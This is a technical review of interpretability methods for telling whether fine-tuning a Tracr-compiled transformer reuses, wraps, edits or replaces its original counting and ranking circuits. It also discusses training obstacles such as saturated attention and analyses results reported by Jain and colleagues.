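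They tested the probes on uncorrelated strings, which is essential because on correlated strings a probe could read the number of b's, subtract one, and appear to find a count of a's that the model no longer computes.

Even on uncorrelated strings, a probe may succeed without the old circuit. If a head in another model spread its attention evenly over the whole string, its output could contain the fraction of letters that are a's. For strings of a fixed length, that's enough for a linear probe to recover the count. The researcher should therefore train the same probe on a model of the same shape that never counted a's, and compare the results.

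Jain and colleagues sensibly use several tools, because each has known weaknesses. But attention maps and probes both observe the model without changing it, so neither can show that the model's answer depends on what they reveal. Because they share this weakness, agreement between them adds less evidence than it seems to.

### Pruning and retraining

Pruning means deleting weights or neurons by setting them to zero. If fine-tuning has only added a wrapper, deleting the right few weights should remove it and bring back the original behaviour. To choose them, Jain and colleagues run the fine-tuned model on its original task, compute the loss L, and calculate for each weight w

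w · ∂L/∂w

They then delete the weights with the largest product of weight and gradient, all in one step, because setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w. For example, deleting a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 should lower the loss on the original task by about 1.

The method therefore searches for deletions that make the model better at counting a's, so we should expect some improvement even without a wrapper. With enough deletions, the search might assemble a new circuit from unrelated weights, since even the tiny XOR network of Méloux and colleagues contained many sub-networks that worked. A recovery is good evidence for a wrapper only if it takes very few deletions and the same number of deletions improves counting much less in a model that never had the circuit.

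Jain and colleagues also checked that their pruned models still gave a range of answers, since the accuracy might have risen only because the models had started to give the most common count every time.

A failure to recover is harder to interpret. Pruning can't undo an in-place edit, because deleting the flag for "b" doesn't restore the flag for "a". The formula is also an approximation that assumes small changes. It is least reliable in Tracr's attention layers, where the weights are very large and the gradients almost vanish.

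In reverse fine-tuning, the researcher trains the fine-tuned model on its original task again and measures how quickly the ability returns. Jain and colleagues argue that if the ability returns within a few steps, fine-tuning can't have changed it much. They use a lower learning rate than in the original fine-tuning, because a quick recovery with small steps is stronger evidence that the ability survived.

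The baseline for judging how quickly the fine-tuned model relearns to count a's is a model that first learned to count b's from scratch and then trains on counting a's. Both models can count b's when the comparison starts, but only the fine-tuned one has ever counted a's. If it learns faster, the difference should come from what remains of its original circuit.

However, the models may differ in other ways that affect how fast they learn. For example, their weights differ greatly in magnitude because one model started from compiled weights and the other from random ones. Relearning may also be quick just because the two tasks are very similar, since a model that counts b's already has nearly everything it needs to count a's.

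A second useful comparison is a model compiled from the program for counting b's and then trained to count a's. It has the same kind of weights and a complete counting mechanism, but it has never counted a's. If the fine-tuned model relearns no faster than this one, its speed reflects general counting machinery rather than a surviving count of a's. If fine-tuning edited the original counter in place, the resulting model would be almost identical to the compiled b-counter and would have no advantage over it. It would probably still relearn faster than a model that started from random weights, so a comparison with only that model could make the result look like a revival.

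### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether a model's output depends on a particular internal value. The researcher runs the model on one string, replaces that value with the one the model computed for another string, and checks whether the output changes as the program predicts.

Take "c a b a a", which has three a's and one b, and "b a b c b", which has one a and three b's. In the compiled counter, the second block writes the count at index 1 into a known set of dimensions. The researcher runs the model on the first string but replaces those dimensions with their values from the second. The base model's answer should change from 3 to 1. After fine-tuning on counting b's, the answer depends on what happened:

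- If there is a wrapper, the answer is 2, which is the second string's one a plus one.
- If there is an edit in place, the answer is 3, because the same dimensions now hold the second string's number of b's.
- If the model counts b's somewhere else, the answer stays at 1, the first string's number of b's.

The result from a single pair of strings could be misleading, so researchers test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps in which the model's output matches the prediction.

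*Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) used this method to check a trained transformer against a program. The task is to add one to a binary number, and the program is written in a version of RASP where every value is true or false. For each place, the program copies the input bit, computes a carry that is 1 if all the bits to the right are 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of those two values is 1. In 1011, the second place from the left has a 0 and a carry of 1, so the output there is 1, and the full answer is 1100.

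Their model had two layers and about 404,000 parameters, and it learned the task from examples. Nobody knew in advance which dimensions held which value, so Lu and colleagues had to search for them. For each value and each layer, they trained a direction d of length one in the residual stream and swapped only the part of the activity that lies along it:

new activity = base + d · (d·source − d·base)

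Here "base" is the activity on the first input and "source" is the activity on the second. The search adjusts d to maximize how often the swaps change the output in the way the program predicts. The researchers then score d on pairs of inputs the search didn't use. Every value is a single bit, so guessing would score 0.5.

A flexible search like this could find a good direction for almost any hypothesis, so Lu and colleagues ran it in cases where it ought to fail. With 16-bit numbers, the scores were:

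| Test | Copied bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, trained model | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Wrong program ("both" instead of "exactly one" in the last step) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Correct program, untrained model | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Correct program, model trained to subtract one | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

In the trained model, the copied bit scored highest after the first attention layer, the carry after the first MLP, and the output bit after the second MLP, the same order as in the program.

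The last row is the most useful for fine-tuning. Adding one and subtracting one share the copying step but need different carries, and the test found the shared step and rejected the other two. A study of fine-tuning must also be able to show that one part of a program has survived and another hasn't.

The scores for the output bit are the weakest evidence in the table, because any model that gives the right answers must represent them somewhere near its last layer, whatever method it used to compute them. The scores for the copied bit and the carry are much stronger evidence about the mechanism.

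Lu and colleagues also measured how misleading probes can be. Linear probes read all three values with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping activity along the probes' directions changed the output as predicted in only 68% to 82% of cases. A probe can use any direction that correlates with the value, including some that the later layers hardly use.

When the search was repeated at 500 points during training, the three values appeared one after another, in the order of the program. In principle, repeating the search while fine-tuning a compiled model could show when the model's answer stops depending on the old count.

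In a compiled model, the researcher can start by swapping the dimensions that the compiler assigned to the variable, which requires no search. If that works, the variable is still in its original place. If it fails but swapping along a trained direction works, the model still uses the variable, but fine-tuning has moved it. The search for a direction should stay simple. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that if researchers allow any mapping between a program's variables and a network's activity, practically any network passes as an implementation of the program.

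### Testing whether two models share a mechanism

An interchange intervention requires a hypothesis about the mechanism, and a fine-tuned model may use a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare two models directly. Such methods could compare the fine-tuned model with the base model, or with a model compiled for the new task.

Overlap between circuits is a poor guide to reuse because circuits can do the same job without sharing parts, as *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) also points out.

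Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, explain why comparing two networks' outputs fails, and why comparing their weights does too. Comparing outputs works only for the inputs that the researcher tries. They trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9, and a comparison on ordinary pictures missed this. A correlated test set has the same problem, since it leaves out all the strings on which a wrapper goes wrong. Comparing weights fails because reordering a network's neurons changes its weight matrices without changing what it computes.

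Their own measure is computed from the weights and ignores such differences. It gives the highest score only when two networks compute the same function on all inputs, apart from a constant factor. But it only works for networks that multiply values together where ordinary transformers use softmax and simple non-linear functions, so it doesn't apply to Tracr's models. It also can't distinguish between two methods that always give the same answer, and studies of reuse often need to.

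Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, studies this problem using compiled models. Two mechanisms with the same outputs can differ in how those outputs change when the model's internals are disturbed. One answer in a lookup table can change without affecting the others, whereas changing a rule that applies to all inputs affects many answers together. For addition modulo 5, which has 25 possible inputs, a lookup table allows 100 independent small changes to the predictions, while a single shared rule allows 4.

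To try this on transformers, Lžičař compiled two RASP programs that mark every "b" that comes right after an "a". One does it directly and the other in smaller steps, and they agree on all 30 strings of up to four letters. Lžičař then removed an intermediate value from the residual stream and tested which pair of directions in the stream best accounted for the effect on the output. The pair the compiler had assigned to that value explained the effect almost perfectly on strings held back from the fitting. Pairs assigned to other values had relative errors of at least 0.67. The best of 500 random pairs came closer, with errors between 0.009 and 0.058.

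The method worked only under fairly strict conditions. When Lžičař applied it to the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one, which is another reason to distrust measurements close to the output. When the two directions in a pair could mix freely instead of being scaled separately, the test failed for three of the four intermediate values, so researchers have to fix in advance which interventions they will allow. The experiment also used the compiler to identify which value to remove, so it doesn't show that the method could find an unknown mechanism.

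*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents a test of whether two models do a task the same way, which doesn't require a description of the mechanism. The researcher makes variants of each model by altering only parts that don't affect how it does the task, then compares the model's internal activity with that of its own variants and that of the other model. If both models work the same way, neither the variants nor the other model should be consistently more similar, and the score is near 1. If each model is always more similar to its own variants, the score is 0.

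The test did well on six compiled programs for detecting rearranged numbers, with 100 variants of each. Models from the same program scored high. Two different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting program and a counting program scored 0.01, so the scores also reflected how similar the methods were.

Using this test to compare a fine-tuned model with its own base model is risky. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so their activity may stay similar even if the answer now comes from a different circuit. The two models also do different tasks, but the theory behind the test assumes that their outputs are close. A better comparison would be with a model compiled to count b's, which does the new task by a known method.

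A more direct approach would be to turn the fine-tuned model back into a program and compare that program with the original line by line. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes such a translation. For a transformer with one layer and one head, the method first writes out everything the model could be doing: four `select` operations that cover every pairing of tokens and positions, two `aggregate` operations, an elementwise operation, and five separate contributions to the prediction. It then removes what the model doesn't need. In the example, only one of the five contributions remains, the one from the tokens that the head gathers.

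Translating a fine-tuned counter into a program this way might show an edit in place as one changed comparison and a wrapper as an extra line at the end. But several programs can describe the same model, so a changed line could come from the translation rather than from fine-tuning. The researcher would still have to swap the values in the model that the new program names and check whether the output changes as it would in the program.

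## Train the compiled weights without breaking them

Most weights in a compiled model are exactly zero, and a few are very large. Standard fine-tuning settings suit learned models, whose weights are distributed very differently. Jain and colleagues found that training compiled models was often unstable, with sudden spikes in the gradient, so they adjusted both the weights and the training method.

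### The recipe

Before training, they add a small random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread they give as 0.001. They then train for 10,000 steps on batches of 96 strings, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. SGD estimates the gradient from one random batch per step, and momentum adds part of the previous step to the next to smooth the updates. The learning rate rises steadily for the first 2,000 steps (the warm-up), then falls along a cosine curve to about a hundredth of its peak. They repeat the run with peak rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, which they label from "large" to "very small" by the standards of ordinary SGD training.

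The noise and the choice of optimiser are both meant to control the spikes. Jain and colleagues blame the spikes on the sparse weights, so they fill in the zeros with noise, which they report does not reduce accuracy. They avoid adaptive optimisers because the instability was worst with them.

An adaptive optimiser such as Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If a weight has had no gradient for a long time, that average is close to zero. At Adam's usual settings, the next nonzero gradient then moves the weight by about three times the learning rate, almost regardless of how small the gradient is. Many weights in a compiled model are in this position. Lindner and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for 300,000 steps to compress compiled models, but they froze the compiled weights and trained only the compression matrix.

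Besides sparsity, the MLP that turns the head's output into a count may also contribute to the spikes, because it is a step function with very steep steps. Counts of 10 and 11 reach it as 1/11 and 1/12, which differ by only 1/132, so the slope between their steps has to be at least 132. The slope is zero on the flat part of each step, so the gradient that passes back through this MLP is zero for most inputs and more than a hundred times too large for a few. At first every input falls on a flat part, but training can soon push some onto the slopes.

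### Unused neurons get no gradient

Compiled weights can also keep gradient descent from finding some solutions, for two reasons. The arguments here and in the next part are inferences from how Tracr lays out its weights, and Jain and colleagues don't make them.

The counting model starts with an attention layer that does nothing and ends with an MLP that does nothing. The simplest way to build such a layer is to set all its weights to zero. Take one neuron in the idle MLP. It reads the residual stream x through its incoming weights w, computes h = max(0, w·x), and adds h·v to the stream, where v holds its outgoing weights. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream after this layer, then

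∂L/∂v = h · G

∂L/∂w = (v · G) · x if w·x is positive, and 0 otherwise

When w is zero, h is zero, so v gets no gradient. When v is zero, w gets no gradient either. If both start at zero, neither changes, and the neuron stays unused however long training lasts. An idle attention head has the same problem, because its value and output matrices are also multiplied together.

A model without noise can therefore learn only by changing parts that already do something, which favours reuse and wrappers. For example, a wrapper that adds one doesn't need any idle neurons, since the last head already copies the count to the output and could learn to copy a 3 into the dimension for 4. A researcher who skipped the noise might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning never builds new circuits, because this model had no way to build one.

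Noise gives each idle neuron a small gradient, roughly in proportion to the noise. If the neuron happens to be useful, w and v then help each other grow, and the growth is exponential. Suppose the weights start at 0.03 and each one's gradient is a tenth of the size of the other. To reach 1, they need about 3,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and 35,000 at 0.001. Because of the warm-up and the decay, the schedule of Jain and colleagues moves weights about as far as 5,040 steps at the peak rate. The new neuron would have time to grow in the first case but not in the second. (Momentum at its common setting of 0.9 speeds up both about tenfold, which would only shift the cut-off to a lower learning rate.)

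### Saturated attention blocks the obvious edit

To count b's with the old circuit, the head in the second block has to start attending to b's. Let s_j be the score that index 1 gives to position j, A_j the resulting attention weight, and v_j the value the head reads there. The head's output o is the sum of A_j · v_j over all positions. If G is now the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient for one score is

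∂L/∂s_j = A_j · G · (v_j − o)

The attention weight A_j is a factor in this gradient, so a position that gets almost no attention also gets almost no gradient.

On the string "c a b a a", the three a's and the start token each score 100 from index 1 and share its attention equally. The "b" scores 0, so its attention weight is e⁻¹⁰⁰/4, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. In single precision, many processors round numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ to zero, and the gradient is then exactly zero. The noise doesn't help much because it shifts the scores by far less than 100.

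This blocks the edit a programmer would make, which is to flag b's instead of a's in the first MLP. The flag of a "b" affects the answer at index 1 only through the score of that "b", so no useful gradient reaches the flag. The ranking model has the same problem with the letter at the new rank. In an ordinary `aggregate` head, a row that selects nothing leaves each letter with an attention weight of e⁻⁵⁰, which is still far too small for a useful gradient.

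A head that attends to a single position is even more rigid. Its output o equals the one value it reads, so v_j − o is zero at that position, and A_j is practically zero at all the others. One example is the last head in the counting model, which copies each position's count to itself. It can learn to change what it copies but not where it copies from, so training the model to count b's at index 2 and bring the result to index 1 would be hard.

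The idle head in the first block is much easier to train. Its weights contain only a little noise, so all its scores are close to zero and it attends almost evenly to the whole string. If it learned to read a 1 from every "b" and a 0 from everything else, it would output the share of b's, which gives the count if all strings have the same length. Saturation therefore makes fine-tuning less likely to edit the old circuit in place and more likely to add wrappers or build new circuits in idle parts. If an experiment found that fine-tuning leaves the old circuit alone, Tracr's scaling factor would be part of the reason.

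### Does the evidence fit?

One result from Jain and colleagues seems to contradict this argument. The head came to attend to b's at a learning rate of 0.01, though not at 0.001.

One possible explanation is that their models were less saturated than Tracr's default would make them. Jain and colleagues don't state their scaling factor. They probably kept the default of 100, since they describe the noise and the optimiser in detail and mention no change to the scale. Checking this would require their code. Counting doesn't need such a large factor. With a factor of 10, an unselected letter would get e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005) times the attention of a selected one. Even 35 unselected letters would have almost no effect on the count, and the gradient for a "b" would be about 10³⁹ times larger than with a factor of 100.

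The other explanation works even at a factor of 100. The a's and the start token share the attention, so their scores do get a gradient, and these scores depend partly on weights that also affect the b's. For example, the key matrix has weights for position 7 that apply whichever letter is there. Large weights amplify such changes. If the query vector has length 10 and the gradient for a score is 0.1, one step on the key matrix at a learning rate of 0.01 can move the score by about

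0.01 × 10² × 0.1 = 0.1

A thousand such steps in the same direction would cover a gap of 100. At a learning rate of 0.001, it would take 10,000 steps, about twice what the schedule provides. Once the b's had a noticeable share of the attention, they would get an ordinary gradient of their own. This estimate is rough because real steps don't all go in the same direction. A researcher could test it by recording the scores of the b's throughout training.

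Published work on saturated attention in learned models gives the argument limited support. In *Attention Saturation and Gradient Suppression at Inflection Layers*, Wang (2025) trained two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One version trained for a single pass through the data and the other for eight. Wang then fine-tuned both on a second set of reviews. The longer-trained version had sharper attention, and the gradients reaching its layers were about 20 times smaller.

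However, the two sets of reviews are very similar, so the longer-trained model probably made fewer mistakes from the start, and that alone would make its gradients smaller. It also ended up slightly more accurate, at 91.3% against 90.5% when all layers were trainable. Wang acknowledges that sharp attention only correlates with the problem, and that showing it's the cause would require changing the sharpness directly.

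Saturated heads also occur in trained models. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) describes small language models in which multiplying all the weights by a large constant would barely change the direction of the internal representations. Most of their heads attended either to about one position or evenly to all earlier positions. Tracr's attention patterns are therefore less strange than they look, but such models may still give the positions they mostly ignore far more than e⁻¹⁰⁰ of their attention.

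### The learning rate can decide the verdict

Both obstacles depend on the learning rate, which determines whether idle neurons have time to grow and whether scores can move far enough for the head to attend to a new letter. The same base model, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, can therefore seem to reuse its circuit at one rate and replace it at another.

Models that weren't compiled can have this problem too. When Jain and colleagues trained their story-writing models to stop producing plot twists, higher learning rates also made the models lose more of their old ability.

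Learning rates are hard to compare between compiled and learned models. Jain and colleagues use "medium" to mean 0.01 with SGD for compiled models, but 0.00001 with AdamW for the transformers that had learned to count. These optimisers turn a gradient into a step in different ways, so the shared label doesn't mean that the two kinds of model were under similar pressure to change. If they behave differently at "medium", the cause could be how the weights were produced or the training settings.

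Comparing runs after an equal number of steps can also be misleading, since a run with a learning rate of 0.0001 may preserve the old circuit only because it has hardly learned the new task. It's fairer to compare models when they reach the same accuracy on the new task, and to report separately any run that never reaches that accuracy.

### Earlier networks built from rules

Researchers were already training hand-written networks in the early 1990s, and they ran into similar problems. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, translated rules about DNA into a network and then trained it on examples. They used much smaller weights than Tracr does. For the rule "A if B, C and D but not E", the unit for A has a weight of 4 from each of B, C and D, a weight of −4 from E, and a threshold of 10. Its output is

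a = 1/(1 + e^−z)

where z is the total input minus the threshold. If the rule holds, z is 12 − 10 = 2 and the output is 0.88. If D is missing, z is −2 and the output is 0.12.

These answers are clear enough to use but not so extreme that learning stops. The sigmoid's slope, a(1 − a), is about 0.1 in both cases. With weights of 100 and a threshold to match, z would be 50 or −50 and the slope would be about 2 × 10⁻²². Towell and Shavlik chose a weight of 4 because it worked well in their tests.

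They also added zero-weight links between all units in neighbouring layers, so that the network could learn conditions missing from the rules. Then they added a small random number to every weight, as Jain and colleagues did three decades later for a different reason. Without this noise, units with identical weights would get identical gradients and stay identical. The spare units weren't stuck at zero like Tracr's, because they output 1/2 when their input is zero, so their outgoing weights get a gradient immediately.

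Their main difficulty was that the networks began with confident answers, even when these were wrong. The usual error measure at the time was the squared difference between the output a and the correct answer d, which gives the gradient

(a − d) · a · (1 − a)

If the output a is 0.999 and the correct answer d is 0, this gradient is only about 0.001. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy, which treats outputs as probabilities and gives a gradient proportional to a − d, or 0.999 here. This shortened training and improved performance on new examples. One of their rule sets initially recognised none of 53 promoters (stretches of DNA that come before genes), but after training, the network built from it did better on new examples than methods that learned from examples alone.

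Cross-entropy can't fix saturated attention, because it compares the model's outputs with correct answers, and the data doesn't include correct values for a head's attention weights. A researcher could supply target attention patterns, as Weiss and colleagues did when they trained transformers to follow RASP programs, but that would impose the mechanism the study is meant to observe. Towell and Shavlik also tried penalizing weights for moving away from their starting values, to keep the trained network readable. In a study of reuse, such a penalty would bias the result towards reuse.

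In *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints*, Omlin and Giles (1992) inserted the rules of a finite-state machine into recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, before training them. They found that even weak hints made learning about ten times faster. In *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, they then extracted rules from the trained networks and compared them with the ones they had inserted. Researchers now want to do something similar with fine-tuned Tracr models.

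A network built from rules also has only as much capacity as the rules require. *Data-Driven Theory Refinement Algorithms* describes Opitz and Shavlik's TopGen, a program that tries various additions to such a network and ranks the candidates by accuracy on held-out examples. Tracr likewise sizes a model to fit its program, so a fine-tuned model might reuse its old circuit partly because it lacks room for a new one. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) avoids these training problems by having a language model write the weights of another model, which then gets no gradient training.

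### Checks to run before training

The researcher should check separately for each possible count that the noisy model still does its original task, because high counts are the most fragile. Suppose the whole factor of 100 is in the query matrix. An error of 0.001 in a key can then shift a score by 0.1. If this raises the start token's score on a string with ten a's, the head outputs 0.0995 instead of 0.0909. That's closer to the value for nine a's, which is 0.1, so the model will probably answer nine. This error could easily go unnoticed if the test set has few high counts.

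The size of the noise is also ambiguous. Jain and colleagues write the noise as N(0, 0.001). In standard notation the second number is the variance, which would make the standard deviation about 0.03. If they meant the standard deviation, the noise is about 30 times smaller. A replication should try both and report which one leaves the base model intact.

The next check is to run a few batches of the new task through the model without updating it, and record the size of the gradient in every layer. Wang measures this for both the weights and the activations passed between layers, which helps show where the gradient disappears. In a compiled model, it also helps to count the weights whose gradient is exactly zero, before and after adding noise.

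Wang uses the entropy of the attention weights as a sign of saturation, with low entropy meaning sharp attention. This measure fails for Tracr's counting head, which is completely saturated but can still have high entropy. When it spreads its attention equally over three a's and the start token, its entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, compared with 1.06 to 1.20 in the sharpest layer of Wang's BERT models. The attention weight on the b's is a better measure.

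Every condition needs several seeds, each with its own random noise and training data order. Different noise gives different idle neurons a head start, so one seed might produce a new circuit while another produces a wrapper. Wang used three seeds, and accuracy varied about as much between seeds as between training methods. Saving each seed's noisy weights and starting the runs at every learning rate from that copy ensures that the noise doesn't cause differences between rates.

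Finally, the researcher can train the noisy model on its original task, using the full schedule at each learning rate. The model already gives the right answers, so the task doesn't require its circuit to change. If the attention pattern still breaks down at a rate of 0.1, similar damage after training on b's is weak evidence that the new task caused it.

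## Read the results for a counting program and a ranking program

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned each compiled model at four learning rates and with seven different shares of correlated strings, for a total of 28 runs per program. For every run, they report accuracy on the original task and on the new task, each measured on both correlated and uncorrelated test strings. The scores on uncorrelated strings are more informative.

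The uncorrelated strings can't have been purely random. In several runs, the counter scored 100% on counting b's and 0.0% on counting a's. About 13% of random 45-letter strings over a nine-letter alphabet have equally many a's and b's, and on those a perfect b-counter also gives the right number of a's. The test set must therefore have left out such strings, which makes the scores easier to interpret because no answer can be right on both tasks.

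### The counter without correlated data

The table shows how well the fine-tuned counter counted b's, its new task, in uncorrelated test strings. Each column corresponds to a learning rate.

| Share of training strings with the correlation | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.8% | 27.2% | 28.7% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 99.2% | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95.9% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
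| 0.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 97.0% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 39.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

In the top row, no training string has the correlation. At a rate of 0.1, the model learned to count b's perfectly and never gave the number of a's. This rules out a wrapper, which could not have computed the number of b's from the number of a's. An edit in place, a second circuit and a replacement would all produce these scores.

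At 0.001 the model could do neither task. It gave the number of b's for 27.2% of the strings and the number of a's for 25.7%. None of the four outcomes fits this run. The old circuit may well have survived, but the model hadn't learned the new task, so the run can't show whether learning it requires changing the circuit.

The lowest rate looks similar on uncorrelated strings, with scores of 28.7% on the new task and 10.6% on the original. But on correlated strings the model scored 0.0% on the new task, which is worse than guessing. The model may have nearly always answered "0". That answer is never right on correlated strings, which have one more b than a's and so contain at least one b, but it is sometimes right on other strings. If so, the 28.7% doesn't reflect any counting.

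The attention maps help distinguish the remaining cases. In the compiled model, index 1 attends to the a's. After training at 0.001, it still attended to the a's and hardly attended to the b's. After training at 0.01, it attended to both letters. At 0.1, the original pattern broke down.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model trained at a learning rate of 0.01 learned to count b's and probably kept its ability to count a's, while the one trained at 0.1 learned the task by a different mechanism. Training at 0.01 therefore added something like a second circuit beside the old one, and training at 0.1 replaced the old circuit.

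The evidence for 0.1 is fairly good, because retraining supports the same conclusion. The evidence that the count survives at 0.01 is weaker. Equal attention to both letters, with unchanged values, couldn't have produced a score of 98.8%, so something else must have changed too. The head might attend much more strongly to the b's or read different values from the two letters, or another part of the model might do the counting. The paper's descriptions differ slightly, with one passage describing the model as attending "primarily" to b's and a caption stressing that it still attends to a's.

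Jain and colleagues also plotted the activity of the MLP neurons. After training at 0.01 or 0.001, neurons that respond to the letter "a" were still active, though in a different output channel. They take this as a sign that the compiled ability is still present. But a model could still mark the a's without counting them, or count them without using the result. A probe could have tested whether the model still counted the a's, and an interchange intervention could have tested whether it used the count, but they used probes only on the models that had learned to count from examples.

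### The counter with correlated data

When every training string had the correlation, the model trained at 0.01 showed the pattern expected of a wrapper. It scored 98.3% on correlated test strings and 0.2% on uncorrelated ones, and it gave the original answer, the number of a's, for only 4.2% of the uncorrelated strings.

The match is good but incomplete. On uncorrelated strings, more than 95% of the model's answers were neither the number of a's nor the number of b's. Jain and colleagues don't report how many of those answers equaled the number of a's plus the constant. If nearly all of them did, the outputs alone would make the wrapper almost certain.

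The attention maps support the same interpretation. After fully correlated training, index 1 still attended to the a's and very little to the b's. In further runs at 0.01, attention to the b's fell as the share of correlated strings rose. The accuracies in the table also fell, but suddenly. The model counted b's correctly 97.0% of the time with 80% correlated strings and 39.3% of the time with 90%, and it failed with 100%.

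A few counterexamples are enough to prevent the wrapper at high learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.1, the model scored perfectly when 10% of the training strings broke the correlation. At 0.001, even when half of them did, the model scored 90.9% on correlated strings and 2.3% on the rest, so it had learned a rule that was wrong for about half of its training examples. At 0.01, the same half-and-half mixture produced a model that was right on at least 95% of both kinds.

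This fits the prediction that gradient descent finds a wrapper more easily than the programmer's edit. Even at a learning rate of 0.0001, where the model learned nothing useful from uncorrelated data, it reached 98.3% on correlated strings when trained on fully correlated data. A low learning rate therefore favours the wrapper because it requires a smaller change.

There are three reasons to read these numbers with some caution. With fully correlated data at a rate of 0.1, the model scored 100% on correlated strings but gave the plain number of a's for 35.8% of the uncorrelated ones, which a rule that always adds a constant would never do. Either the model's rule depends on something besides the number of a's, or the uncorrelated strings include counts that never appeared in training. All four accuracies for a rate of 0.001 with 80% correlated strings are also identical to those for 0.0001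 with 90%, which may be a copying error. Finally, the table gives a single figure for each run, with no spread across seeds, so small differences between neighbouring entries may mean nothing.

### Deleting one weight

The best evidence for a wrapper comes from pruning. Jain and colleagues deleted a single weight from a counter fine-tuned on correlated data, and its accuracy at counting a's rose by more than 60 percentage points. This happened in models trained with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, but not with 0.1 or on uncorrelated data.

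The method looks for weights whose deletion helps the original task, so some improvement would be unsurprising. But it's hard to see how deleting one weight could create a working counter that wasn't already there. The pruned models also still gave a range of different counts. The same search found no such weight in the models trained on uncorrelated data, which makes them a partial control. That doesn't show the original circuit was gone from those models, though, because pruning can't reverse changes to the circuit's existing weights.

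In plots of the pruned models' answers, the pruned weights are labeled B1WV97-0 and B1WK148-1. These labels probably refer to the value and key matrices of the head in the second block, which does the counting. If so, the wrapper the models learned is a change that makes the counting head miscount by one, rather than a separate step that adds one to the finished count.

A change to the keys could do this quite simply. In the compiled model, a string with three a's gives a head output of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, which the next MLP turns into a count of 3. Suppose a new key weight makes one extra position score as highly as an "a", whatever letter is there. The output becomes

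1/(1 + 3 + 1) = 0.2

and the same MLP turns this into a count of 4. Deleting the weight would restore the correct count. This mechanism is a guess, but it would explain how a single weight can shift every answer by one, which a step after the count could do only with a separate change for each possible value.

Such a model would still contain almost all of the original circuit, so the main conclusion of Jain and colleagues would hold. But their formula g∘f, in which the old ability runs first and the wrapper then changes its result, would describe only the model's outputs, not the order of its internal steps. Someone who looked for the wrapper only in the last layers would miss it.

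### Retraining on the original task

Jain and colleagues next took counters that had learned to count b's and trained them to count a's again. They compared these with models of the same kind that had learned to count b's from scratch. The fine-tuned models recovered quickly at all three learning rates tested, including 0.0001. The models that started from scratch reached the same level only at the highest rate, 0.01, and took longer.

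That's good evidence that something useful for counting a's was left over from the compiled weights. It doesn't show that the count of a's itself survived, because the paper doesn't report the further comparison with a model compiled to count b's.

Attention maps from before and after retraining give more direct evidence. Models fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01 went back to attending to the a's when they were retrained at 0.001 or even 0.0001. Models fine-tuned at 0.1 didn't recover this pattern, even though they were retrained at higher rates of 0.01 and 0.001. This difference appeared on three example strings. Fine-tuning at 0.1 therefore seems to have destroyed the original circuit, while fine-tuning at 0.01 left enough of it for small steps to restore.

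One retraining curve also suggests that a high learning rate is damaging in itself. About 1,000 steps into retraining, the fine-tuned model performed worse at a learning rate of 0.01 than at 0.001. Jain and colleagues explain that the larger steps first push the model through a kind of "retraining" phase. If a rate of 0.01 disrupts the circuit even while the model is returning to its original task, some of the disruption during fine-tuning may have little to do with counting b's.

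They also print a table of accuracies after retraining, but its column labels can't be right. According to one row, a model scored 96.5% on the original task and 100% on the new task for the same correlated strings. The two tasks have different correct answers for every one of those strings, so the scores can't add up to more than 100%. The published conference version has the same labels, with two groups of columns under identical headings. The numbers are unusable until someone corrects the labels, so the evidence on retraining comes from the curves and the attention maps.

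### The ranking program

This table shows how well the fine-tuned ranking model found the letter at its new rank in uncorrelated test strings:

| Share of training strings with the correlation | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 52.6% | 28.5% | 91.1% |
| 0.2 | 97.1% | 46.0% | 28.0% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.6% | 92.6% | 20.8% | 91.8% |
| 0.6 | 96.7% | 82.5% | 20.1% | 90.8% |
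| 0.8 | 98.6% | 72.9% | 19.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 97.1% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 14.4% | 14.0% | 88.6% |

The counting program learned more from uncorrelated data at high rates than at low ones. For the ranking program, the lowest rate worked well, the two middle rates worked badly, and the highest worked best.

Jain and colleagues use attention maps to explain why the lowest learning rate, 0.0001, gave different results from the others. In the compiled model, the head in the first block sorts and the head in the third block reads out the answer. Training at the lowest rate left the sorting pattern intact, but the last head read a different letter. At all the higher rates, the sorting pattern was distorted and the last head no longer attended to the right letter. MLP neuron activity showed the same split.

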